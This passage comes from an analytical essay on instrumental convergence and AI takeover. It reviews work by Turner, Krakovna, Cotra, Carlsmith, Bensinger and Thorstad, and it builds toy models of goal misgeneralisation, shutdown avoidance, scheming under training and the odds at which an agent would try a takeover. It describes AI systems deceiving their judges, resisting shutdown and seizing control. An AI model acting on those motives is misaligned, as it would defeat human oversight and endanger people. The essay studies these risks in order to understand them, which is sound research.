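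"Goal" may be too simple a word for what these agents learn. The training algorithm uses a policy, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues let the CoinRun agent walk through the wall at the end of the level. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had usually been, but the policy kept going through the wall all 114 times it got there. The policy seems to have learned to move right and the critic to value the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin.

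*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains when standard training allows this, using the example of a mouse that should find cheese in a maze. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is in the top-left corner in 99% of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to that corner does as well as possible in those mazes and loses at most 1 in each of the others, so its average score is within 0.01 of the best possible. If training only gets within 0.02 of the best average, the score can't rule this mouse out. If the cheese is nearly always somewhere else after release, the mouse will nearly always fail.

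They propose minimising the policy's largest regret instead of maximising its average score. Regret is the gap between the policy's score and the best possible score in a given maze. An adversary searches for mazes with high regret, so it keeps moving the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to follow the cheese. They prove that a policy whose largest regret is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best average score on any mixture of the mazes. In their experiments, regret-based training methods were more robust than standard training but didn't always find such a policy.

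The guarantee assumes that developers can train the agent in the revealing situations once they have found them, and that the reward is correct there. Both assumptions are hard to satisfy for a takeover. The revealing situation would be one in which the agent could seize control and get away with it. Developers can only simulate that situation, and a capable agent might be able to tell that it is simulated.

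Thorstad accepts that trained systems will be misaligned to some degree, but he points out that even an AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. The argument for a takeover requires much worse misalignment, in which the agent cares far too little about people losing power, or cares so much about something else that it outweighs their loss. He thinks such severe misalignment becomes less likely as systems learn from more varied data. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave the right moral reasons. It also explained why collecting keys and ignoring chests would be a mistake.

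Those answers show that the model understood what people want, but an agent can understand this and still be motivated by something else. The o3 version that broke its promise, for example, probably knew what a promise was. Thorstad makes a stronger point when he says that no known example of goal misgeneralisation is nearly as severe as the takeover claim requires.

### Agents that developers can redirect

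Turner and Tadepalli extend the theorems beyond optimal policies by considering any procedure that takes a setting and returns a probability for each outcome. The setting might be a reward function, a list of utilities or a single number. They call a procedure *retargetable* if changing the setting can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

In a simplified version of Pac-Man, the player can die immediately, eat a cherry or eat an apple. If the player maximises utility, the permutation argument applies as before. We can swap the utility of death with that of the cherry or the apple, so at least twice as many settings lead to survival as to death.

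Under the general theorem, if each setting that favours the smaller set of outcomes has n distinct variants that favour the larger set, then at least n times as many settings favour the larger set as the smaller. This answers the question about multiple swaps that Turner and colleagues had left open.

The procedure doesn't have to be optimal. It could read a number from 1 to 6 and choose death only when the number is 1. Turner and Tadepalli also show that the theorem covers a simple learner that tries actions, estimates their rewards and then picks the one that seems best. The theorem doesn't cover a procedure that does the same thing whatever the setting.

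It also matters whether the developer can redirect the agent among moves or among outcomes. Suppose a game has five possible first moves, and four are fatal. If changing the setting redirects the agent among *moves*, most settings make it choose a fatal one. For most settings to lead to survival, changing the setting must redirect the agent among the *outcomes* of those moves, and the agent must be good enough at the game to reach them.

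Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that is hard for AI because rewards are rare. DQN, an early deep learning algorithm, never leaves the first room under any of the reward functions they consider, so choosing a different one of those rewards can't redirect it to another room. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, searches much more widely and probably can be redirected. They expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable, since people value such methods because they can train agents for many different tasks. Writing in 2022, they thought the agents of the time didn't resist being switched off because they couldn't learn anything so complicated.

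They label the final step as speculation. A capable trained agent may pursue goals it represents internally, and different reward functions would probably give it different goals. If so, advanced training would produce power-seeking agents under most settings of the reward function.

This argument improves on the earlier theorems because it requires only that a change in the reward produces a suitable change in what the agent does, not that the agent wants reward. But "most settings" is still a count of possible reward functions, and a developer uses only one of them. A company that trains a robot to tidy bedrooms could have rewarded it for many other things, and the fact that most of those would require the robot to stay switched on tells us little about the robot that tidies bedrooms. Turner and Tadepalli say that their results don't prove that anyone will build an unaligned AI that seeks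 power, and that the results aren't worrying if the AI's goals match human interests.

### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, start from a particular training process and ask which goals are consistent with it. The "training-compatible goal set" contains every reward function for which the trained agent's behaviour in training was optimal. For CoinRun, the set includes reward functions for reaching the coin and others for reaching the end of the level. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any goal in the set.

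The agent then finds itself in a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on. The states it can now reach never came up in training, so their rewards can be anything. Swapping those rewards doesn't change how the agent behaved in training, so the new goal is still in the set. The permutation argument therefore works for trained agents too, as long as we only rearrange the rewards of states that never came up in training.

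Suppose a robot trained in a warehouse starts up in an unfamiliar office. It can shut down or enter one of three rooms and stay there for good. Its training fixed the rewards for places in the warehouse, but the rewards for shutdown and the three rooms could be 100, 3, 2 and 1 in any order.

In this model the robot collects the reward for shutting down once, but a room's reward at every step it spends there. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, staying in a room is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + ... = 10 times its reward. If shutdown has the reward of 100, it is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90, and the best room is worth 0.9 × 3 × 10 = 27, so the robot shuts down. In any other order, one of the rooms has the reward of 100 and the robot carries on. It therefore avoids shutdown in three-quarters of the 24 orders, like the robot in the corridor.

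This matches the general result. If the agent can keep returning to any of n states, and γ is high enough that each state's reward counts more than once, the agent avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals.

The fraction can be higher. If the four rewards are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the robot carries on in all 24 orders, because even when shutdown has the reward of 4, it is worth only 3.6, while the room with a reward of 3 is worth 27.

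Krakovna and Kramar's result depends heavily on their assumption that no reward is negative. If the rewards are instead −4, −3, −2 and −1, shutting down is worth at least −3.6 and staying in a room is worth at most −9, so the robot shuts down in all 24 orders. Developers often use negative rewards, for example to make an agent finish its task quickly.

The paper's other stated assumptions are that the agent learns a goal, that there are finitely many states and actions, that the discount factor is high, and that the agent can't get from the new situation back to any state it visited in training. The paper also assumes that the shutdown state was not part of training. If developers had trained the robot to shut down when asked, and it treated shutting down in the office as the same thing, training would constrain its reward for shutdown.

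The assumption I find hardest to accept is that every compatible goal is equally likely. CoinRun, their own example, is evidence against it. Langosco and colleagues trained agents from several random starting points, and all of them misgeneralised in the same way. If training had picked among the compatible goals at random, some of those agents would presumably have gone for the coin. Something about the network or the training algorithm seems to have made running to the right easier to learn.

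Real goals probably also still apply when the agent enters a new place. Krakovna and Kramar describe a goal as a representation of features that the agent likes or dislikes, but their proof lets the reward of each new state vary freely. A robot that cares about delivered parcels would value the office according to whether it had parcels to deliver.

### Cotra's argument

The researcher Ajeya Cotra made perhaps the fullest case for the takeover claim in her 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. She describes how a company might train a particular system, which she calls Alex, and asks what Alex would learn, rather than starting from random goals.

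The company first trains Alex to predict and imitate, then applies reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, with rewards largely from human judgements. Cotra makes three assumptions. Companies race to build the most powerful systems they can and don't stop before those systems could defeat humanity. This kind of training, at a larger scale and with harder tasks, is enough to produce a system that can do scientific research by itself. And companies work hard to make their systems behave well in everyday use, but take only the most obvious precautions against a takeover.

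Human judges sometimes give a higher score to a flattering answer than to an honest one, or fail to notice that a result is fake. In those cases, an agent that always tried to be honest and helpful would get less reward than one that understood its judges and did whatever would make them give a high score. Cotra calls the second strategy "playing the training game" and expects a system as capable as Alex to learn it. When the judges catch and penalise a deception, Alex may learn to be honest, or to deceive only when nobody will notice.

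Once the company puts many copies of Alex to work on research, people understand less and less of what the copies are doing. If Alex wants reward, it can get more by taking control of the process that produces reward and preventing anyone from interfering. If Alex wants something else, good behaviour is useful to it only while people can retrain it or shut it down. Either way, it has a reason to take over as soon as it can expect to succeed.

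Cotra's argument therefore doesn't depend on Turner being wrong about reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes a related argument that agents with misaligned goals would behave well while they expected supervisors to penalise anything else. It argues that the reward for this behaviour would strengthen the misaligned goals that motivated it. It calls the final step, in which such agents gain enough power to threaten humanity, speculation.

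The argument is weakest where it divides the possible motives in two. Alex might want something else that gives it no reason to take over, such as helping the person it is working with, within limits that it also cares about. An agent like that would lose some reward when judges made mistakes, but training doesn't remove every trait that slightly reduces reward, as with the mouse that always goes to the corner. It could leave Alex honest in a few cases where dishonesty would have earned more reward. Cotra would answer that each such case puts pressure on Alex's honesty, and the results of Højmark and colleagues suggest that the pressure is real. How strong it is depends on how often the judges make mistakes that Alex can exploit.

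Her conclusion is also explicitly conditional. She predicts what happens if companies don't take enough countermeasures of the kind the title mentions, such as training their judges to catch deception or looking inside the network for signs of it.

### Counting goals

Even if many different goals would lead to good behaviour in training, one still needs a reason to think training will produce a dangerous one. Carlsmith discusses one such reason at length in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He calls a model a "schemer" if it performs well in training because it expects this to help it gain power later. Almost any ambitious long-term goal, such as making paperclips or finding mathematical proofs, could motivate a model to do that, while developers intend relatively few goals. So there seem to be many more ways for training to produce a schemer than a model with the intended goal.

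Carlsmith thinks the number of possible goals that would lead to scheming is a reason to take scheming seriously, but he doesn't claim that training picks goals in proportion to their number. He put the chance of scheming at about 25% for agents that have goals, are sophisticated enough to scheme, and are trained by standard methods. He also notes, as reasons for comfort, that scheming may not be a good way to get power and that it requires extra reasoning, which training might discourage.

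Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't work. Almost all functions that fit a set of training examples give nonsense on new ones. If we predicted by counting functions, we would expect a network that learned to recognise cats in its training photographs to fail on new photographs. Networks usually do well on new photographs, so counting functions must be a bad way to predict what a network will learn.

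The reply refutes any argument that gives every possible function the same weight. A defender of counting can instead weight each possibility by how readily training finds it. Simple functions then get most of the weight, which explains why the network recognises new cats, and it remains possible that schemers get a lot of weight too. The odds of a schemer become

(number of scheming goals × their average weight) / (number of other goals × their average weight)

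Suppose there are 1,000 scheming goals for every intended one, and each extra bit of complexity halves a goal's weight. If a schemer takes 10 more bits to encode than a model with the intended goal, the odds of getting a schemer are 1,000 to 1,024, or about even. With 15 extra bits, they are 1,000 to 32,768, or about 3 to 100. If the schemer is two bits simpler, they are 4,000 to 1. Nobody knows these numbers for a real network, and small changes in complexity matter far more than the count. One reader of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* made the same point in a comment, saying that counting arguments aren't valid unless they are grounded in "the neural net prior", meaning the network's built-in tendency to learn some things rather than others.

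Thorstad makes a similar objection to the permutation argument. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Being able to swap the two numbers doesn't show that he could easily have grown up wanting to rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options creates many more rearrangements in which he commits a crime, but hardly raises the chance that he will commit one. He thinks a superintelligence that learned its values in a reasonably good environment would be no more likely than he is to have the rearranged ones.

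He is right that a rearrangement isn't a probability. But his example assumes that the upbringing worked, and the other side doubts that AI training does. The CoinRun agent also had a reasonably good environment, where it reliably reached the coin, yet it still learned to run to the right. The other agents did the same, so this wasn't bad luck. A better forecast would need an account of which values a given kind of training tends to produce.

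Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a "behavioral selection model", on which we should expect an AI to have motives that make it behave in ways that get those motives selected. An AI that wants reward, one with a collection of habits built up in training, and one with an almost arbitrary long-term goal can all score very well. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and needs no unnecessary instrumental reasoning, but that several similar motives are plausible for the same reasons.

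*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results in deployment, depending on the motive behind it. It also notes that the model leaves out an important possibility, that an AI may reflect on its own motives and change them. An AI that had only ever followed its graders might one day question why it should, and we couldn't predict its decision from its training record.

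## Whether the danger lies in plans rather than in agents

Some writers think we can predict the danger without knowing which motives training produces, because most ways of doing a sufficiently hard task would harm people. Zack Davis expressed this view in a group discussion, calling instrumental convergence "a fact about reality (about the space of possible plans), not AI psychology". Turner quotes the remark at the start of *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* (2026) and argues against it.

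### Bensinger's random plan

Rob Bensinger (2023) gives a fuller argument in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. By a "plan" he means a sequence of actions, including thoughts and written outputs, that pushes the world towards a state that is hard to reach. His example is a plan to invent fast whole-brain emulation, which is software that reproduces the workings of a human brain at high speed. He considers a plan drawn at random, with some weighting by length, from all the plans that anyone could write in a formal language. If all we know about the plan is that it would succeed in producing brain emulation, Bensinger thinks that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone.

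(The weighting is needed because there are infinitely many possible plans, and they can't all be equally probable. Bensinger doesn't specify one, but we can halve the weight for every extra bit, as in the example of scheming goals.)

Bensinger argues that the vast majority of successful plans for inventing brain emulation, though not all, are lethal. He gives three reasons. Brain emulation is so hard to invent that a successful plan usually involves gaining enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it includes steps to gather resources and eliminate threats. Finally, people are both a resource and a threat, as Bostrom had said, and might even build a rival superintelligence. Bensinger thinks this conclusion surprises us because nearly all the impressive plans we know of came from humans, who have much the same values and ways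 of thinking.

If he is right, some obvious precautions, such as letting an AI recommend plans but not carry them out, are less useful than they seem. If the plan itself is dangerous, people who follow it step by step will cause the same disaster the AI would have caused.

One reader objected that a weighting by length might favour harmless plans. A plan to take over the world and then invent brain emulation could easily be longer than a plan just to invent it. Suppose there is one plan of each kind, and the lethal one takes 20 more bits to write down, so that it has about a millionth of the weight. The odds that a successful plan is the lethal one are

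(weight of lethal plan × its chance of success) / (weight of harmless plan × its chance of success)

If the lethal plan always works and the harmless one works half the time, the odds are about two in a million. If the harmless plan works only one time in a million, the odds are about even. Bensinger's argument is therefore strongest for tasks at which harmless plans almost always fail, or for which there are far more lethal plans than harmless ones. He limits it to "superhumanly ambitious" goals, but he doesn't estimate how often harmless plans fail at them or what proportion of the plans are lethal.

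Another reader expected the short successful plans to look like "run this program on your computers, then do what it says", where the program creates an extremely intelligent AI. He thought this made the argument mostly circular. Bensinger replied that it only adds a step to the explanation of how a random plan destroys the world. That is a fair defence of his prediction about random plans, but if those plans are lethal because they build an AI with the wrong goals, the danger does come from an agent. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had made a related complaint in reply to the Twitter thread that became *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. Ngo said that agents trying to achieve goals were exactly what worried him, and he objected to Bensinger calling this a misconception.

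Bensinger also needs a premise that connects random plans to real machines. His premise is that current machine learning is on track to produce systems more like randomly drawn plans than like the plans of a civilisation of human geniuses, though he concedes in a footnote that neither is a particularly good approximation. So his full argument includes a claim about how AI systems will choose their plans, even though he says that the danger is "in the task itself".

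### Most goals or most plans

Turner uses "AI psychology" to mean anything that affects how an AI works out what to do next, including its goals, rules of thumb and search method. According to Turner, Davis and Bensinger claim that most *plans* that achieve a hard goal involve dangerous behaviour. He calls this "success-conditioned convergence" and argues that it differs from instrumental convergence, which he treats as a claim about most *goals*.

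It can be true that most successful plans are dangerous without it being true that most goals lead to danger, and vice versa. Suppose an AI might have any of ten goals, that 100 plans could achieve each goal, and that the AI always picks the plan most likely to succeed. If 99 of the plans for each goal are dangerous but the safe one is most likely to succeed, the AI behaves safely whichever goal it has, even though most successful plans are dangerous. If instead only one plan for each goal is dangerous but it is the most likely to succeed, the AI behaves dangerously whichever goal it has, even though 99% of the successful plans are safe.

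Turner accepts that reality limits what any planner can do. He imagines himself in a long hallway with a room full of apples at one end and one full of bananas at the other. The doors open only one way and he has only a few minutes. He can't eat both kinds of fruit, however he thinks about the problem, but the hallway doesn't determine which he eats.

Turner concludes that both kinds of convergence depend on the AI's psychology. Claims about most goals need an assumption about how an AI turns its goals into actions, such as the retargetability condition in his theorem with Tadepalli. Claims about most plans need an assumption about how likely the AI is to choose each plan, such as Bensinger's weighting by length. Given the same list of plans, for example, an AI that is averse to lying would choose a different one from an AI that hates people.

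### The alignment tax

To predict what an AI will do, Turner says, we have to assume some function that takes the set of possible plans and returns the one the AI carries out. He thinks people who locate the danger in the task are tacitly assuming this function:

Pure success: choose the plan with the highest probability of success.

He compares it with a function that has a safety constraint, which he assumes for the sake of argument never mistakes a dangerous plan for a safe one:

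Safe success: choose the *safe* plan with the highest probability of success.

The alignment tax is the difference between the two probabilities of success. In Turner's view, reality determines the size of the tax, but whether an AI would accept the lower probability depends on the AI.

Suppose a company asks an AI to develop brain emulation within ten years, and the AI finds three plans. It could seize most of the world's computers, which has a 90% chance of success but would kill a great many people. The other two plans harm nobody. It could rent computers and work with existing laboratories, which has a 60% chance, or use only the company's own equipment, which has a 40% chance. An AI that only maximises its chance of success would seize the computers. With the safety constraint, it would rent computers instead, which lowers its chance of success by 30 percentage points.

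The constraint need not be absolute. If the AI values success at 1 and the harm at −h, seizing the computers is worth 0.9 − h and renting them is worth 0.6. The AI rents them whenever h is greater than 0.3, so it can care much less about the deaths than about the project and still choose the harmless plan. On a harder task, where the harmless plan had a 1% chance of success, h would have to exceed 0.89.

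At one extreme, no safe plan exists. Turner's example is the task of torturing everyone forever, where he agrees that the danger is in the task. An AI with the safety constraint would have to refuse. He adds that neither Davis nor Bensinger thinks tasks like brain emulation belong in this category. At the other extreme, safe plans are easy to find, and any danger comes from the AI's psychology. In between, both the task and the AI's psychology matter. An AI that finds a dangerous plan with a high chance of success might reject it and keep looking for a safe one, or it might stop looking.

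The number of dangerous plans can still matter when the tax is zero, if the tax is only a difference between probabilities of success. If 99 dangerous plans and one safe plan all have a 90% chance of success, an AI that cares only about success and breaks ties at random picks a dangerous plan 99% of the time. Turner could reply that the tie-breaking rule is part of the AI's psychology, and that a single safe plan among 100 isn't easy to find. Both replies are reasonable, but the second makes the tax depend partly on how hard the AI has to search.

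The number of dangerous plans matters even more if the safety constraint makes mistakes. Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous plans and ten safe ones, and every dangerous plan is more likely to succeed than any safe one. A filter approves all the safe plans and rejects each dangerous one with 99% probability, independently of the others. On average, it approves ten dangerous plans. An AI that carries out the approved plan most likely to succeed will almost certainly choose a dangerous one, because the chance that the filter rejects all 1,000 is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. An AI that checks the plans in random order and carries out the first one approved will choose a dangerous plan only about half the time.

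The plans and the filter are the same in both cases, so Turner is right that the method of choosing matters. But Bensinger is also right that a large number of dangerous plans makes safety harder. Even the more cautious method is far too risky here, and a filter good enough for a task with five dangerous plans would be nearly useless for this one.

Another argument is that companies will prefer AIs that don't limit themselves to harmless plans, since those AIs succeed more often. In a footnote, Turner calls this an argument about economic competition, which requires reasoning about AI psychology. It might still be a good argument, but it depends on how customers and regulators treat a company whose AI harms people to finish a project.

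### The gas comparison

The best reply to Turner came from a reader who accepted that an AI's design matters in principle but thought this didn't settle much. If two equal containers of gas have a sliding door between them, and you try to close it when more than 55% of the particles are on one side, you will fail. The natural explanation is that very few arrangements of the particles are that uneven.

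If each particle is equally likely to be on either side, the chance of the imbalance is about 27% with 100 particles, 0.14% with 1,000 and less than one in 10^22 with 10,000. An ordinary container holds far more. In principle, you could still succeed with a device that tracked the particles and moved the door extremely fast to let them through in only one direction. So the result depends on how you close the door, but nobody would explain your failure by saying you closed it the wrong way.

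The reader thought the same might be true of AI. If most programs that lead to a mind-uploading device would also kill humanity, that fact could be a good first explanation of why a particular AI that built one killed people. He took no strong position on whether this explanation is right, and objected only that Turner can't rule it out by noting that we could choose programs more safely. Turner answered that it is still wrong to blame the set of programs *rather than* the way we choose among them, and that how much psychology matters depends on the task and its alignment tax.

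The reader is right about the logic. The gas comparison works because the result is the same for almost every way of closing the door. Someone who closes it slowly, quickly or with their eyes shut will fail, since none of these methods responds to where the particles are. AI developers, by contrast, choose systems partly for how they behave. They train a system on human writing, reward some of its plans, penalise others and test the result. The comparison holds only if this training and testing makes little difference to how often the system chooses a dangerous plan.

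Researchers could test this in simulated worlds small enough that they could list every plan and mark the dangerous ones. They would calculate what share of the successful plans are dangerous, then give the same tasks to AIs trained in very different ways and compare how often each AI chose a dangerous plan. If the rates stayed close to that share regardless of training, the gas comparison would be a good one. If ordinary training greatly lowered the rates, we would have to explain an AI's behaviour mainly by how its developers made it.

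The tasks would have to get harder as the test went on, because Bensinger's claim is about tasks beyond human ability. Good behaviour on easy tasks with a low alignment tax would therefore be weak evidence against it. If even well-trained systems made dangerous choices steadily more often as the tasks got harder, that would be evidence for it.

Bensinger's readers disagreed about whether training resembles random sampling. Quintin Pope argued that the standard training algorithm is nothing like picking at random from all the networks that perform well. Another reader cited research suggesting that it comes fairly close, since the networks it finds resemble those one would get by repeatedly setting a network's numbers at random until it performed well. Even if that is right, picking a network at random from those that perform well is different from picking a plan at random, because a network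 that predicts human writing well may tend to produce plans like those that people write.

Pope also pointed out that human plans don't look like random ones, although humans came from a process of search too. He added that any method of producing plans can be described as random sampling with some weighting, so anyone arguing that AI will lead to disaster has to say which weighting AI systems will have. One reader answered that it is enough for an AI's weighting to differ from ours, because an arbitrary weighting is unlikely to favour the same plans. Pope replied that people's brains also differ in what they readily learn, and this doesn't put them all hopelessly at odds with one another. The exchange didn't settle whether AI systems differ from people by much more than people differ from each other, which is an empirical question.

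### Turner's weaker conjecture

Turner's *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* leaves open a weaker conjecture, that optimising hard for success will by default produce AIs that select dangerous plans, in large part because there are so many such plans. It doesn't argue that advanced AI will be safe. The filter example shows how the conjecture could hold. An AI might have learned to reject almost every dangerous plan, yet search so thoroughly for the plan most likely to succeed that it keeps finding dangerous ones its filter misses.

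The conjecture depends on what "optimising hard for success" does to an AI. Developers may select very strongly for systems that complete tasks without producing one that searches every possible plan for the most reliable. A programming system, for instance, might have learned to start writing code when someone asks for a program. It could understand that controlling more computers would raise its chance of finishing and still not treat that as a reason to take them.

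## From wanting some power to taking over

Even an AI that takes extra computers to finish a program may stop at a few. The takeover claim is about AIs that continue until people have lost control. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) argues in detail that some AIs might do this by 2070.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans, and carry them out, using a model of the world. And that model is accurate enough to show them what they could achieve by gaining power over people. In brief, his six premises are that by 2070:

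1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways, in any situation they would meet after release, than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use.
4. Some released systems will meet situations in which they do this, with a high impact, such as more than $1 trillion of damage between them.
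5. This power-seeking will grow, in total, until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith put the probability that all six premises are true at about 5% in April 2021 and at more than 10% in May 2022. A modest change in the probability of each premise is enough to double the total. If each premise had a probability of 61%, given the ones before it, the total would be about 5%. At 68% each, it would be about 10%.

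According to Thorstad, the leading arguments for premises 3 and 4 depend on instrumental convergence. Proponents defend premise 4 by saying that power helps agents achieve many different goals, and premise 3 by saying that it is hard to find a useful goal that power wouldn't serve. Premises 1 and 2 are about technology and economics, and premise 6 is about what would count as a disaster. Premise 5 depends partly on how much power the systems want and partly on how well people can stop them.

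Carlsmith doesn't think every AI with the wrong goals would seek power. Suppose a system that runs an electrical grid is supposed to supply two towns, but a flaw in its goals makes it supply only one of them during certain storms. This could do a lot of harm, but it isn't an attempt to gain power. It would become one if the system hacked into other computers to plan its deliveries, or resisted when people tried to take the grid away.

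To connect the two, he proposes a hypothesis that he also calls "Instrumental Convergence". If a system of this kind sometimes makes plans that serve goals its designers didn't intend, then by default we should expect that in some physically possible situation it would seek power they didn't intend it to have. This is weaker than it sounds, because the situation may never arise. A bank clerk who would steal only if the vault were open and every camera had failed might work for forty years without taking anything. Premise 4 therefore adds that some systems will actually encounter such situations.

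### How far an agent would go

Thorstad separates three claims, each stronger than the one before. The first two, Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit, are roughly the usefulness claim and the pursuit claim. The third, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, adds that the pursuit would go far enough to disempower humanity permanently if it succeeded. Thorstad uses his own case to show how the first can be true and the second false. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He would refuse even though the robbery, unlike Gallow's attempt to become a billionaire, would be quick and certain to succeed.

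The step to the third claim is larger. Most people pursue money to some degree, but far fewer would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to gain permanent control over humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because an attempt would fail, but also because most people don't find such control appealing.

These examples show that an agent can want power without wanting to take over. But they are weak evidence of how often a machine would be like Thorstad, who refrains because of values that a machine may not have.

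Thorstad says that Carlsmith's argument needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but premise 5 as worded requires less. It says that the combined effect of power-seeking will be to disempower humanity, which could happen even if no single system sought that much power. A thousand employees who each steal a little can bankrupt a company without any of them meaning to. A defender who relies on this reading must also explain why the systems would all go wrong within a fairly short time. Carlsmith says in a later essay that this is necessary if the systems act separately, because otherwise people could catch the first cases and correct the rest.

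### The argument from misalignment

As Thorstad reconstructs it, the most common informal argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit has two premises. The first is that people will soon deploy many misaligned agents. The second is that misaligned agents would probably pursue some things far enough that succeeding would disempower humanity.

The second premise is plausible only for the two severe kinds of misalignment that Thorstad describes. An agent might care too little about people losing power, which he calls "catastrophic underweighting", or care about something else enough to outweigh that loss, which he calls "rapid swamping". He asks why we should expect developers to build and release such agents.

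One answer is that developers reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Russell imagines a more serious case, in which people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible and it gives everyone tumours so it can test treatments on them.

Thorstad replies that this danger mainly affects systems whose goals someone must write as a simple formula. A system that understands language and morality needn't take its instructions so literally. As evidence, he cites GPT-4o's refusal to give people tumours, even when he told it to suppose its sole aim was to cure cancer quickly.

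The refusal is better evidence of what the model understood than of what a capable agent would do with a real opportunity. GPT-4o was answering a question about an imaginary case, after its developer had trained it to give answers that people find acceptable. A system would refuse whether it cared about patients or had only learned which answers people like.

Thorstad himself mentions the main reason for caution when he discusses why misaligned goals are hard to detect. He says a system that wanted to disempower people would be unlikely to help itself by telling us. If a well-meaning system would refuse 99% of the time and a deceptive one 98% of the time, a refusal changes the odds between them by only about 1%.

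This doesn't weaken Thorstad's main objection, which is that nobody has shown that severe misalignment is likely. He can be right about that even if GPT-4o's answers don't show that it is unlikely.

### The choice as a calculation

Carlsmith now thinks his 2021 report left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague. In his 2025 essay, part of a series called *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he says we have to compare an AI's best "rogue" option, in which it seeks power in ways nobody intended, with its best alternative. He says it isn't enough to point out that the AI has some incentive to seek power. He likens the AI to an employee deciding whether to hack into her company's payment system. She might consider how content she is with her job, how much she would gain, how she feels about stealing, how likely she is to succeed and what would happen if she failed.

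A small model captures most of this. Let a successful takeover be worth 1 to the agent and a failed one 0. If the agent cooperates with people instead, it gets v. A takeover attempt succeeds with probability p, and the agent's aversion to making one costs it c, whether or not it succeeds. The attempt is then worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c, so the agent makes it only if

p − c > v

The table gives the chance of success that an agent would need to exceed before it tried.

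| Aversion (c) | Cooperation worth 0.9 | Cooperation worth 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 25% |
| 0.1 | never tries | 30% |
| 0.5 | never tries | 70% |
| 0.8 | never tries | never tries |

Control would be useful to both agents, since it is worth 1 to each, while cooperating is worth 0.9 to the first and 0.2 to the second. But the first agent already gets nearly everything it could want by cooperating, so a slight aversion to seizing control is enough to stop it from trying, even if it were certain to succeed. With the same aversion, the second agent would try if it had a one-in-three chance of success.

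The p in this model is the agent's own estimate. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* assumes the AI judges its chances reasonably well. An overconfident agent would make more attempts, and more of them would fail.

In the model, one of Thorstad's two kinds of severe misalignment, swamping, is also more dangerous than the other, underweighting. Suppose that on another scale, where failure is still 0, an agent values cooperation at 9 and control at 10, and its aversion to a takeover is 5. Dividing by 10 gives v = 0.9 and c = 0.5, so it never tries. If we cut its aversion to almost nothing, which is underweighting, it still needs a 90% chance of success. If we instead leave its aversion at 5 but make control worth 100, which is swamping, dividing by 100 gives v = 0.09 and c = 0.05, and the agent tries whenever its chance is above 14%. Its aversion and the value it places on cooperation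 haven't changed, but both are now small compared with what it could gain.

### Limited goals and risk

An agent with a limited goal can usually achieve most of it without much power, so its v is close to 1. Time limits also make an agent less likely to seek power. Carlsmith notes that an agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to hack into other computers, even if they would help a lot.

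But a limited goal doesn't rule out a takeover, as Bostrom's example of the 32 paperclips suggests. In an essay for the blog The Roots of Progress, Crawford (2023) discusses a similar example from a wiki on AI alignment, in which an AI wants only to keep a button pressed. For any plan that keeps it pressed with a probability of 0.999, another plan raises this to 0.9999 by using the energy of one more star. In our model, v is 0.999 for such an agent. It attempts a takeover only if it is more than 99.9% sure of success and has almost no aversion to taking over, but an agent far more powerful than everyone else might meet both conditions.

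Crawford argues that nobody would want to build this agent, because using up a star to get from 99.9% to 99.99% would gain far too little. Companies have an incentive to build systems that recognize when a gain isn't worth the resources. This is a reasonable prediction about what companies will want, but they may not get what they ask for, since a trained agent can learn a different goal from the one its developers had in mind. Crawford also considers the worry that an AI that doesn't pursue its goal very hard might build another that does, but he dismisses this as speculation on top of speculation.

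Open-ended goals are different, because an agent that wants as much as possible of something may get only a small part of it by cooperating. How much this matters depends on the agent's attitude to risk. Suppose people would let it use 4% of the resources it could control after a takeover. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, v is 0.04. If it values them in proportion to the square root of their amount, the first few per cent matter most and v is 0.2. In that case, it would need an 81% share to raise v to 0.9.

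The consequences of failure matter as well. If a failed attempt is worth −f instead of 0, the agent tries only if

p > (v + c + f)/(1 + f)

For an agent with v = 0.2 and c = 0.1, the threshold is 30% when f is 0 and 65% when f is 1. People can raise f by arranging for the agent to lose something it cares about if it rebels, although Carlsmith thinks we should be extremely wary of using punishment to make AI safe. They can also raise v by giving the agent more of what it wants, which he says we may have moral reasons to do anyway.

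### Regard for others

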